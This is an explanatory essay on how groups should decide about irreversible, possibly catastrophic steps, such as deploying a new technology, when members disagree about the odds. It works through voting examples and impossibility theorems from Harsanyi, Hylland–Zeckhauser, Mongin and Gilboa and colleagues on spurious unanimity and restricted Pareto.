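# Collective decisions about irreversible risks when people disagree about the odds

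## One irreversible choice and many estimates of its risk

Groups sometimes face a step that they can take only once. It may bring large benefits or cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the members disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Releasing a genetically modified organism into the wild or deploying a very capable AI system can be such a step. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied how such a group should decide, usually by splitting each person's opinion into a probability of catastrophe and a value for each possible outcome.

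Suppose three voters, Ana, Ben and Chen, must decide by majority whether to deploy a new technology. If they wait, each gets 0. If they deploy, each gets 1 if the technology is safe and loses *L* if it causes a catastrophe, where *L* can differ between voters. A voter's *risk belief*, *p*, is the probability he or she assigns to catastrophe if the group deploys. A voter's *values*, which economists also call tastes, are how good or bad he or she considers each outcome, regardless of its probability. In this example, *L* summarizes those values.

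Deploying brings 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −*L* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *L* = 1 − *p*(1 + *L*).

Waiting is worth 0. A voter who wants the better average therefore votes yes when 1 − *p*(1 + *L*) is above zero, which is to say when

*p* < 1/(1 + *L*).

| Voter | Risk belief *p* | Loss *L* | Cut-off 1/(1 + *L*) | Average worth of deploying | Vote |
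|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 50 | 2.0% | 0.949 | Yes |
| Ben | 5% | 10 | 9.1% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Chen | 30% | 50 | 2.0% | −14.3 | No |

The technology goes ahead, two votes to one.

The averaging step calculates *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to the walker, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The choice therefore depends on the distances between the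 values as well as their order. Ana, Ben and Chen all rank safe deployment above waiting and waiting above catastrophe, but for Ben catastrophe is 10 times as far below waiting as safe deployment is above it, and for the other two it is 50 times as far.

*L* measures only that ratio. The scale is chosen separately for each person, with waiting set at 0 and safe deployment at 1, so an *L* of 50 for both Ana and Chen doesn't mean they would suffer equally. The voting rule doesn't require comparing how much different people would suffer, although adding up their losses would.

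The probability in the formula is a *subjective probability*, a person's degree of belief. Deploying an untried technology has no known odds, unlike buying a lottery ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an intermediate case, in which a mountaineer has good weather statistics but must still judge how far they apply to the day of the climb.

Some people would object that no chance of catastrophe, however small, is worth taking. In the example, their *L* is infinite and their cut-off is zero, so only certainty could change their vote. *Decision Theory* answers a similar thought by noting that many people who would refuse to gamble their life for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. That answer is less convincing when the risk is the end of everything. *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), another entry in the same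 encyclopedia, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of its kind but lists infinite value and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it, and a catastrophe without precedent may raise both. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published, a minister made the related complaint that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that one can price, and that economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale. The example uses finite losses and exact probabilities because the disagreement is hard enough without these problems.

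### What nobody can read from a ballot

An official who sees only the votes can infer nothing from Ana's yes except that her *p*(1 + *L*) is below 1. Ben also voted yes, with a risk belief 50 times as high as Ana's, and Chen voted no despite having exactly the same values as Ana. A voter with Ana's belief of 0.1% but an *L* of 2,000 would have voted no, since the cut-off would be 0.05%, and a voter with Chen's belief of 30% but an *L* of 2 would have voted yes. Any risk belief strictly between 0 and 100% is consistent with either vote, given a suitable *L*.

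The outcome depends on what the voters believe about the risk. If all three held Ana's belief, they would vote unanimously to deploy, and if all three held Chen's, they would vote unanimously to wait. If all three held Ben's belief of 5%, only Ben would vote to deploy, and deployment would lose. With their actual beliefs, the group deploys, even though two of the three (Ben and Chen) think the risk is above 2.0% and two of the three (Ana and Chen) have values on which any risk above 2.0% is too high.

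An official with more time could separate the two ingredients by asking more questions. To find Ana's *L*, the official could offer her imaginary lotteries between safe deployment and catastrophe at stated odds, varying the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and waiting. For Ana, that happens at a 1 in 51 chance of catastrophe. Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built a theory on it. To find her beliefs, the official could offer her the same prize on different events and see which event she would rather bet on. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences over a very rich set of such options obey certain axioms, they fix a single probability function. A vote gives only one of the many comparisons this proof requires. Even a complete set of preferences may not be enough. *Decision Theory*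 explains that in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two things is more likely.

People who are asked for their probabilities may misreport them to influence the group's decision. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) finds that even people who share the same tastes and differ only in their beliefs have reason to do this, since each can pull the group's combined estimate towards their own. Chen, for example, might report 90%, knowing that the group will average the reports. If the event is near, the group can pay people for accuracy. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) is motivated by cases where this is impossible because the event is far off or a bad decision could be catastrophic, and gives volcanic eruptions and irreversible warming as examples.

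### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken values

The split between tastes and beliefs matters because most of the literature treats them differently. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) describe a woman, Mary, who picks one of two cups because she likes coffee and believes that the cup holds coffee. Everyone else is convinced that it holds tea. Nobody would tell Mary that she is wrong to like coffee, but she may well be wrong about the cup. When it comes to social welfare, they write, "only probabilities admit a notion of correctness". Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) likewise write in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that "tastes cannot be wrong". People with incompatible beliefs cannot all be right, and if somebody is mistaken, it is hard to rule out that everybody is. The true risk in the example may differ from all three estimates (0.1%,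 5% and 30%) and may even lie outside their range.

On this view, Ana and Chen disagree only about the facts, so a study that convinced them both would end their dispute. Such a study would not bring Ben's *L* up to 50, because *L* reflects his values, and the group can only take those into account or outvote him.

It is less clear what a correct probability would be for an event that happens once or not at all. If the technology turns out to be safe, that doesn't show that Chen's 30% was wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler know of no objective way to measure the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, but they think it makes sense for people to argue about that chance and try to persuade one another. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the relevant probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable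 observer would have given the present evidence. This definition explains what it means for an estimate to be mistaken, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whose estimate is mistaken.

Bostrom also doubts the other half of the asymmetry. He thinks humanity's present understanding of what is valuable may be confused, so a group that got every probability right could still choose a badly flawed future. If he is right, *L* can be mistaken too. It is easier to assume that it can't be when the values concern a person's own life, as with Mary's coffee, than when they concern everyone who might ever live.

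The same split causes trouble even for the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. If Chen's estimate of the risk fell to 1%, all three would prefer deployment, and the principle would imply that the group should deploy. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle uses people's preferences but not their reasons for them, which in this framework can only be their probabilities and utilities. Some agreement is spurious, meaning that it exists only because differences in beliefs and differences in values cancel out. Mongin also warns against confusing preferences with votes, since people may, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them rank last. The Pareto principle does not apply to such cases, but Ana, Ben and Chen vote according to their preferences.

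### When nobody can undo the choice

The arithmetic so far would be the same for a reversible choice. An *irreversible option* is a choice that, once taken, removes the chance to choose again. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Nobody can recover an afternoon spent on tennis or five years of delay in drilling for oil. He thinks people who worry about irreversibility have one of two better ideas in mind. Either they want to keep options open until they know more (the worth of doing so is *option value*), or they mean that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from others and have no substitute. The first idea applies to the example, because a group that waits can still deploy next year, while a group that deploys cannot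 go back to waiting. Waiting can also be irreversible, and Sunstein notes that this may be true of delay on climate change.

The most obvious consequence is that the group cannot undo a wrong yes. It can reverse a wrong no at the next vote, though it will have missed the benefits in the meantime. Bostrom observes that the usual way of handling danger, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and improve the safeguards, fails "when there is no opportunity to learn from failure".

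Repetition would also have helped to settle who was right. If the group could deploy repeatedly under identical conditions, nine safe results in a row would favour Ana's 0.1% over Chen's 30% by more than 20 to 1. Favouring Ana's estimate over Ben's 5% as strongly would take 60 safe results in a row. A single safe deployment favours Ana over Chen by a factor of only 1.4. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* quotes Carl Sagan's remark that theories of apocalypse are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". The lack of repetition also weakens the case for maximising expected utility, because one of the standard arguments for doing so is that it gives the best results in the long run, and a group that may not survive its first bad outcome cannot rely on that argument.

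Very low risk estimates deserve particular suspicion because, as Bostrom argues, the chance that the analysis behind them contains a crucial flaw may be much larger than the risk it reports. Suppose Ana's 0.1% comes straight from such an analysis. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is flawed, and that the risk would then be Chen's 30%, her overall risk belief should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. That is above her cut-off, so she should vote no. Any chance of a flaw above roughly 6% is enough to change her vote.

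In the extreme case, nobody survives to pay or be paid. If people would survive the catastrophe, Ana and Chen could bet on it. A contract that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens, at a price of 0.10, looks good to both: Chen expects to gain 0.20 by buying it and Ana 0.099 by selling it. The group could learn something about its members' beliefs from the prices in a market for such contracts. But if the catastrophe kills everyone, Ana never pays, and Chen, knowing this, won't buy at any price. The forum post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why the big betting sites have no markets on human extinction, since anyone could buy "No" and never face a loss. The problem is smaller if some people would survive. Another post, *futarchy xrisks and near misses*, mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges, whose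 price would rise with the risk, but adds that someone who bets on catastrophe still profits only if it happens. Promises of compensation fail for the same reason as bets, since Ana and Ben could not compensate Chen after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Votes, experts and vetoes

The group could decide in three broad ways. One is by majority vote, in which case it deploys. Majority rule takes everyone's values into account, but it also lets their errors about the risk affect the decision.

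Or the group can defer to experts about *p* and leave *L* to the voters. A variant is to combine all the members' estimates of *p* by some form of averaging. An expert estimate of 1% would produce three votes for deployment, 5% would produce two votes against, and 15% would produce three against, so the experts would often need to know only whether the risk is above or below 2.0%. But there may be no experts on an event without precedent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to predict its odds by induction, and that the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't help.

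The third answer is to give a *veto right*, the power to block an option whatever the others want, to people who would bear the risk. If Chen has one, the group delays deployment. If all three do, the group deploys only when each member's risk belief is below that member's own cut-off, so the most worried person decides. If Ana is right about the risk, each of them loses a little under 1 in expected utility for as long as Chen's veto lasts. If Chen is right, the majority's decision to deploy without the veto gives Ben an expected loss of 2.3, and Ana and Chen 14.3 each. These figures favour the veto only for someone who already gives Chen's estimate some weight, and a veto-holder can also block an option out of timidity or to get a bribe. Vetoes also can't be given to everyone at risk. Bostrom notes that future people might gladly pay the present generation to be careful, but have no way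 to make the offer.

The evidence on these answers is of very different kinds. A theorem can establish that certain principles are incompatible, whatever people are like. Voting and economic models work out the consequences of assumed beliefs and payoffs, so their results are only as good as those assumptions. In laboratory experiments, real groups make real choices, but the experimenter's budget limits the stakes. Surveys and forecasting tournaments record what people think *p* is, but nobody can check those estimates against a catastrophe that has not happened. Real institutions have faced such decisions with everything at stake in a handful of cases, but no one can rerun them under a different rule.

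## Why a group cannot always follow its members' unanimous preferences

The Pareto principle requires a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences, which works well as long as everyone agrees on the odds. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the founding theorem of the field. It assumes that all the members use the same probabilities and that both the members and the group rank options by expected utility. If the group also obeys the Pareto principle, the value it puts on each outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' values for that outcome. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi saw this as a strong argument for utilitarianism, though the theorem doesn't establish what the weights should be.

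The proof uses the fact that halving the chance of a gain halves its contribution to expected utility. Each member's score for an option is therefore a linear function of the probabilities, and so is the group's. Under the version of the Pareto principle that covers ties, the group should be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's score can then depend only on the members' scores, and because the scores are all linear, it must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision.

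Suppose Dora and Emil must decide whether to deploy a new technology. Both value waiting at 0, safe deployment at 1 and catastrophe at −*L*, as in the earlier three-person vote. *L* is 50 for Dora and 1 for Emil, and both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. The expected utility of deployment is −4.1 for Dora and 0.8 for Emil, which averages −1.65. If the group first averages the two losses to get 25.5 and then calculates the expected utility, it also gets −1.65. When members share the same odds, the two methods always give the same result, so a group that uses averaged values never rejects something both members want.

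### When the members disagree about the odds

Now let Dora put the risk at 1% and Emil at 30%.

| | Risk belief *p* | Loss *L* | Average worth of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1% | 50 | 0.49 |
| Emil | 30% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Group, using averages | 15.5% | 25.5 | −3.11 |

Dora and Emil both want to deploy. A group that averages their beliefs and their values should wait, and by a wide margin.

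The reversal comes from averaging *p* and 1 + *L* separately and then multiplying the averages. A member wants to deploy when *p*(1 + *L*) is below 1, and it is 0.51 for Dora and 0.60 for Emil. Multiplying the averages also brings in two combinations that neither of them holds: Dora's belief with Emil's values, which gives 0.02, and Emil's belief with Dora's values, which gives 15.3. The result is the mean of all four numbers, 4.11, which is above 1 and so favors waiting. Nearly all of it comes from the 15.3.

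Gilboa and colleagues credit Howard Raiffa with noticing this pattern in 1968, in the case of a decision-maker who consults a panel of experts. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should follow the averages, even when the panel unanimously preferred another option.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that other ways of combining opinions have the same problem as averaging. They required that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopt any belief its members all share, and that its decisions never violate the Pareto principle. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, whatever the others think.

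Much the same problem arises even if the group doesn't have to handle beliefs and values separately. Mongin drops that requirement in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993; journal version 1995). He assumes that the group has one probability function and one utility function and obeys the Pareto principle, but he doesn't restrict how the two functions are chosen. He also takes the members' opinions as fixed, rather than asking for a rule that works for any opinions they might have. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, also by Mongin, gives a two-person version of the result. If the two members have different beliefs, and their values are neither the same nor exactly opposite, the group must copy both the beliefs and the values of one of them.

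Suppose Dora wants a bicycle and Emil wants a piano, and neither cares what the other gets. The technology is about to have a safety test. Dora thinks it has a 1% chance of failing, and Emil thinks it has a 30% chance.

1. Offer Dora either the bicycle if the test fails, or a lottery ticket with a known 1% chance of winning the bicycle. She is indifferent, and so is Emil, who doesn't care about bicycles.
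2. By the Pareto principle for ties, the group is indifferent too. If it puts any value on Dora having the bicycle, it must therefore give the failure a probability of exactly 1%.
3. The same offer to Emil, with the piano and a 30% ticket, shows that if the group puts any value on Emil having the piano, its probability must be exactly 30%.
4. It has only one probability, so it must ignore Dora's gains or Emil's.

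If *a* is the weight that the group gives to a member's values, *p* that member's belief and *p*₀ the group's belief, then *a*(*p*₀ − *p*) = 0 for each member, so Dora and Emil can't both have a positive weight unless they agree. A stronger version of the Pareto principle also requires the group to prefer an option that is better for one member and no worse for anyone else. If Dora and Emil disagree, no rule satisfies this version. Even dictatorship fails, because a group that ignores Emil is indifferent about giving him a free piano.

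Groups of three or more can sometimes avoid this problem. Mongin's theorem for such groups applies only if the members' beliefs or values vary enough. Values vary enough if each member has a preference between two options that everyone else is indifferent between. The earlier vote by Ana, Ben and Chen had only three possible outcomes, which is too few for this. If that group gave Ana's values about 5.1 times the weight of Chen's, it could adopt Ben's estimate of 5% and never overrule a unanimous preference. This works because Ana and Chen have the same values, and their beliefs, weighted in this way, average 5%. But nobody would choose those weights for any other reason, and adding the bicycle and the piano to the list of outcomes would bring the problem back.

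The argument also assumes that the bicycle is worth as much to Dora if the test fails as if it succeeds. That assumption is harmless for a safety test but not for a catastrophe, since few things are worth the same to someone who is about to die. Mongin therefore examined what happens if values can depend on events in any way. The group can then add up its members' own expected utilities, 0.49 for Dora and 0.40 for Emil, and it will never go against a preference they share. But choices no longer reveal a definite probability, so the group cannot say how likely the catastrophe is. When Mongin used a theory that allows values to vary but still determines each person's probabilities, dictatorship returned, although only for events about which the members' values differed enough.

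### The duel

Dora and Emil's unanimous choice might still be right, because both gain on average from deploying if Dora's 1% estimate is correct. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which no odds would let everyone gain on average.

Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. In the order "first man wins, no duel, second man wins", the first man's utilities are (1, 0, −5) and the second man's are (−5, 0, 1). If each is 90% sure that he will win, each expects

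0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4,

and both prefer to fight.

The two men cannot both be right, since the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 180%. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would not want to fight. Let *q* be the first man's chance of winning. He wants to fight only if *q* − 5(1 − *q*) is above zero, which requires *q* to be more than 5/6, or about 83%. The second man wants to fight only if *q* is less than 1/6. Between the two figures neither man wants to fight, and outside that range only one does. A group that weighs the men equally can reject the duel without estimating *q*, because whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4, compared with 0 for calling it off.

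Suppose two rival blocs must decide jointly whether to end a moratorium on a dangerous technology. Each bloc values controlling the technology at 1, keeping the moratorium at 0 and seeing its rival in control at −5. Each is 90% sure that it would gain control first, so both vote to end the moratorium. They would still do so if both accepted a 5% chance of an accident, which each values at −5, and remained 90% sure of winning otherwise. Each would then expect 0.855 − 0.475 − 0.25 = +0.13. An observer who gave the blocs equal chances of winning if there was no accident would expect each to lose 2.15. The blocs agree about the chance of an accident but disagree about who would win, and their estimates cannot both be right.

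### Whether such an agreement is a reason to act

The agreement between the duellists, like that between the blocs, is a case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. He gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour that is modernising fast. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little convenience, since they think their country is too small to attract the neighbour's businessmen. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge as soon as the people agree, but Mongin thinks their agreement does not justify paying for it.

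Mongin's argument starts from an observer who must judge on society's behalf and needs reasons for ranking one option above another. In his view, a preference alone is not a reason, just as a person's taste for reading over exercise is not a reason to read. The observer can only use reasons that the people themselves have. When those reasons conflict, as they do over the bridge, the observer has no basis for a ranking. This doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea. The observer could side with one camp and support it, but would then be relying on that camp's reasons and not on the agreement.

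Mongin shows that, in the standard theory, two people will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many pairs of options if their probabilities differ at all and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One camp wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the bargain is worthwhile. Mongin says that the observer still has no reason to build. But most political coalitions work like this, since each party votes for the whole bill to get its own part. The objection to the duel is stronger because at least one of the men agreed to it because of a mistake, while nobody in this version is wrong about what the bridge will do.

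One reply, based on autonomy, is that the duel is nobody else's business because the two men are adults who know the stakes and have consented. Gilboa and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a liberal society might have no preference about the duel, and they do not argue for stopping it. They claim only that society cannot use the men's agreement as an argument in favour of the duel.

Respect for autonomy is not enough to defend the Pareto principle, though. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a planner who respects unanimous preferences only when the outcomes are certain, and otherwise defers to each person only on matters that affect nobody else, such as the colour of that person's shirts. Even these two modest conditions lead to the problem with the bicycle and the piano. A planner with a single probability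 can't defer to both Dora and Emil even on their private gambles, so a society that respects autonomy has to leave such matters unranked. The two blocs can't do the same, because they must either keep the moratorium or end it, and the accident could also harm people outside both blocs who have not consented to the risk.

The other reply is that overruling both men is paternalistic, because the observer would be imposing a belief that neither man holds, such as that the duel is an even match. This objection has some force in the case of Dora and Emil, where the group can refuse to deploy only by rejecting Dora's estimate of the risk, and Dora may know best. It is weaker in the duel, because any estimate of the odds, including either man's own, implies that one of them should back out. The observer therefore doesn't need to claim any knowledge of the men's marksmanship.

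The paternalism charge raises the question of what people have authority over. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin argues that people may have authority over their values but not over the facts. He therefore leans towards respecting unanimity about outcomes while forming beliefs separately, though he admits that values and beliefs are hard to separate. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they have learned from science, and a large fortune is worth little to someone who knows that he will die tomorrow. If values depend on beliefs in this way, people can also agree about outcomes for contradictory reasons.

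### Weaker standards of rationality

The theorems' assumptions may be too strong, since few people have a precise probability for an unprecedented catastrophe and a group may not need one. Much of the recent work tests whether allowing less precise beliefs solves the problem.

In the simplest model of this kind, a person has a range of plausible probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range. If the answer depends on which probability is right, the person withholds judgement. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that this partly eases the problem. If Dora considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible and Emil anything from 5% to 30%, the group can give weight to both people as long as its own range stays within their overlap, from 5% to 10%. If their ranges don't overlap, the group must ignore either Dora or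 Emil.

Nakamura, in a paper first circulated in 2025, shows how fragile this relief is. In his model, probabilities can be more or less plausible instead of simply in or out. Each person has a function *c*(*p*), which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and grows as they become less plausible, and judges option *f* at least as good as option *g* if

(expected utility of *f* at *p*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ (expected utility of *g* at *p*)

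for every *p*. An option may thus do somewhat worse at a far-fetched probability without losing the comparison. These preferences can have gaps and can even run in circles, so the model demands very little of the members or the group. Yet the group can give weight to everyone only if there is a probability that all of them consider *most* plausible. Dora and Emil might both take everything from 1% to 30% seriously, but if 6% seems likeliest to her and 7% to him, the group has to ignore one of them. Like Mongin, Nakamura assumes that each member has some pair of outcomes about which only that member cares.

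Shared beliefs may not be enough either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study how a group should treat people who withhold judgement. Their principle is that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform that will bring one of them 30 and the other −70, depending on events. Both think the chance that the first politician gains could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80% the first expects +10 from the reform, and at 20% the second does. So neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, and by the principle the group shouldn't either. But the average of 30 and −70 is −20 whatever happens, so a group that weighs the two politicians equally must prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that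 even when everybody has the same range of beliefs, a group that follows the principle must take its values from one person, unless that range is a single probability.

They trace this to spurious unanimity too, since each politician withholds judgement because of the end of the range that favours him or her. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), supports that diagnosis by getting a positive result from the same kind of principle when the odds are known and people hesitate only about values.

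Pivato and Tchouante cite a 2021 result by Hayashi that the Pareto principle also leads to dictatorship when people judge every option by the least favourable probability they consider plausible, even if they all have the same beliefs. Judging options this way is one form of caution about catastrophes.

### From theorems to votes

Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply to a majority vote, because a vote does not require the group to assign a probability to catastrophe. If everyone prefers to deploy and votes accordingly, deployment wins, so majority rule never overturns a unanimous preference between two options. A parliament can approve a power station in one vote and pay for an evacuation plan in the next, even if no single estimate of the risk would justify both. The theorems apply to a group that wants its decisions to be consistent with one another, or to an agency that must publish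 one risk estimate and act on it.

They also don't settle which requirement to give up. Mongin reports that most writers would keep the group's rationality and drop the Pareto principle. But a unanimous vote may bind a government even if it is poor evidence that the choice is good. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. He doubts that spurious agreement seriously threatens democratic sovereignty.

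The choice of a voting rule can itself depend on spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps back a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. A constitution may therefore deserve less deference than its unanimous support suggests.

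The theorems also do not excuse a government that ignores its opponents. Gilboa and colleagues worry that a ruling party with a narrow majority could cite the theorems as proof that nobody can represent everyone. They answer that the proofs depend on a version of the Pareto principle that society has no reason to accept.

No proof can show how often real groups agree for contradictory reasons. Mongin's infinitely many cases are combinations of events and outcomes that a theorist can write down, and few of them will ever be on a ballot. Finding those few means asking people for their reasons as well as their votes. Asking each of the two blocs for its chance of winning would be enough, since the answers would add up to 180%. Dora and Emil would have to reveal both their beliefs about the risk and their values, and somebody would then have to decide whether an agreement like theirs should count.

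## Rules that discount agreement resting on conflicting beliefs

Given the impossibility theorems, a group has two options. It can relax the Pareto principle so that only some agreements count, or it can keep the full principle and do without probabilities of its own. Economists who choose the first option disagree about which agreements should count.

Ana and Ben make a good test case if we leave Chen out. Both want to deploy. Ana puts the risk at 0.1% and has a cut-off of 2.0%, while Ben puts it at 5% and has a cut-off of 9.1%. At Ben's 5%, deployment would be worth −1.55 to Ana, so they agree partly because they disagree about the risk. Their case is less extreme than the duel, because both would still want to deploy if Ben adopted Ana's odds.

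### Agreements about known odds

Gilboa and colleagues proposed the best-known weakening of the Pareto condition, *restricted Pareto*, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (journal version 2004). They call an option a lottery if all the members agree on the probability of every event that affects its outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. Agreement about other options does not count. Ana and Ben disagree about the probability of catastrophe, so under this rule their shared wish to deploy gives the group no reason to deploy.

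A group satisfies restricted Pareto exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The part about values is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about probabilities holds even though the condition covers only events on which the members agree, because disagreements can cancel out. Suppose Ana gives a second accident a 5% chance and Ben gives it 0.1%, and it cannot happen together with the first. Both then think there is a 5.1% chance that one accident or the other will happen. They are indifferent between winning a prize if either accident happens and entering a lottery with a known 5.1% chance of the same prize. The group must be indifferent too, so its own probabilities for the two accidents must add up to 5.1%. Enough constraints like this one force the group's probabilities to be a weighted average of its members'.

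The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and without further conditions some of them could be negative. If Ana and Ben have equal weight, the group puts the risk at 2.55% and *L* at 30, so deployment is worth 1 − 0.0255 × 31 = +0.21. The group deploys because of these averages, not because its members agree. If Ben's belief had more than about 64% of the weight, the group would put the risk above 3.2% and wait.

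Pivato and Tchouante object that people can agree on a probability by accident, because each knows something the others don't. In a story version of their example, a prototype gives a strange reading that has four possible causes. A faulty sensor, a software bug or an operator's mistake would be harmless, but the fourth cause would make deployment disastrous. Ana has ruled out the bug and the mistake. Ben has ruled out the sensor and the mistake. Each gives a 75% probability to the one harmless cause they have left and 25% to the disastrous one. Because they agree on the odds, restricted Pareto requires the group to prefer a bet that the cause is harmless to an equal bet that it isn't, even though together they have ruled out every harmless cause.

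This problem, known as complementary ignorance, can arise even if everyone starts from the same beliefs. It is avoidable, because a planner who knows the members' probabilities well enough to apply restricted Pareto can see which causes each member has ruled out. Averaging discards that information. In the story, averaging 25% and 25% gives 25%, but the correct probability is 100%.

Pivato and Tchouante also think one theorem shouldn't settle both the group's values and its beliefs, since choosing values is an ethical problem and forming beliefs is a problem about evidence. Their axiom applies only to bets whose odds nearly everyone must agree on, whatever else they believe. Two people may have very different expectations about next year's average temperature, but as long as their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will think there is about a 10% chance that its tenth decimal digit is zero.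 Learning something about the climate wouldn't change this. If the group follows unanimous preferences among bets of this kind, its values must be a weighted sum of the members' values, but its beliefs are unrestricted. That suits a group that wants its voters to supply *L* and its experts to supply *p*, though it doesn't help if the experts disagree.

### One set of odds that would satisfy everyone

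Restricted Pareto excludes some agreements that look harmless. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues describe Ruth, who wants $100,000 for a start-up that would net well over $10 million if it succeeded. She gives it a 90% chance. Tom, who runs a venture capital fund, gives it 10%, which is enough for him to invest. They can't both be right, but Tom would be even more eager to invest if he adopted Ruth's odds. By contrast, if two people bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will pass $100, and one thinks the chance is two-thirds while the other thinks it is one-third, no single probability would make both of them want the bet.

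The condition that separates the two cases, *no-betting Pareto*, requires everyone affected by a change to prefer it given their own beliefs. There must also be some single probability that would lead them all to prefer the change if they all held it. Nobody has to hold that probability, and it doesn't have to be plausible.

An official can check the second part of the condition with a short calculation that uses only the payoffs, without asking what anyone believes. That part fails exactly when there are weights for the people involved that keep the weighted total of their payoffs from rising in any possible outcome. In the duel, equal weights show that it fails, because the total falls by 4 whoever wins.

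Ana and Ben's agreement passes. Both gain if the technology is safe, so no set of weights can make the total fall in every outcome. Both would want to deploy if they shared any probability below 2.0% that the technology is unsafe, and Ana's own estimate is already below 2.0%.

The same reasoning covers any technology that benefits everyone if it is safe. Some probability of catastrophe is low enough to make everybody want to deploy, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If *L* were a million for both Ana and Ben, a probability of one in two million would be low enough. A group that unanimously wants to deploy such a technology always meets the second part of the condition, so no-betting Pareto supports the same deployments as the ordinary Pareto principle.

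The condition does make a difference when the members are rivals. In the earlier example, two blocs want to end a moratorium because each is 90% sure it will gain control of a technology first. Their combined payoff is −4 if either bloc wins and −10 if there is an accident, so no shared odds could make both of them want to race, and their agreement doesn't count. A race between two such rivals always fails the test when losing is at least as bad as winning is good. If losing were only half as bad as winning is good, and accidents were unlikely enough, the agreement would count, because at even odds both sides would gain on average. No-betting Pareto can disqualify an arms race in which each side expects to beat the other, but not a joint venture in which everyone underestimates the same danger.

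Gilboa and colleagues defend their test by showing that people who want a trade it excludes would also be willing to gamble. If they had no risks left to share, at least two of them would still accept a pure bet against each other, and a bookmaker could design it without knowing their beliefs. However, two changes can each pass the test when their combination fails it. In principle, the blocs could first give one of them its gamble without making the other worse off, and then give the other its gamble. Each step would affect only one bloc, so there would be no disagreement about the odds. But the first step needs an outcome in which one bloc controls the technology and the other is no worse off, and their rivalry rules that out. For trades in money, Gilboa and colleagues prove that no sequence of permitted steps can reproduce a pure bet if every step only moves existing wealth around.

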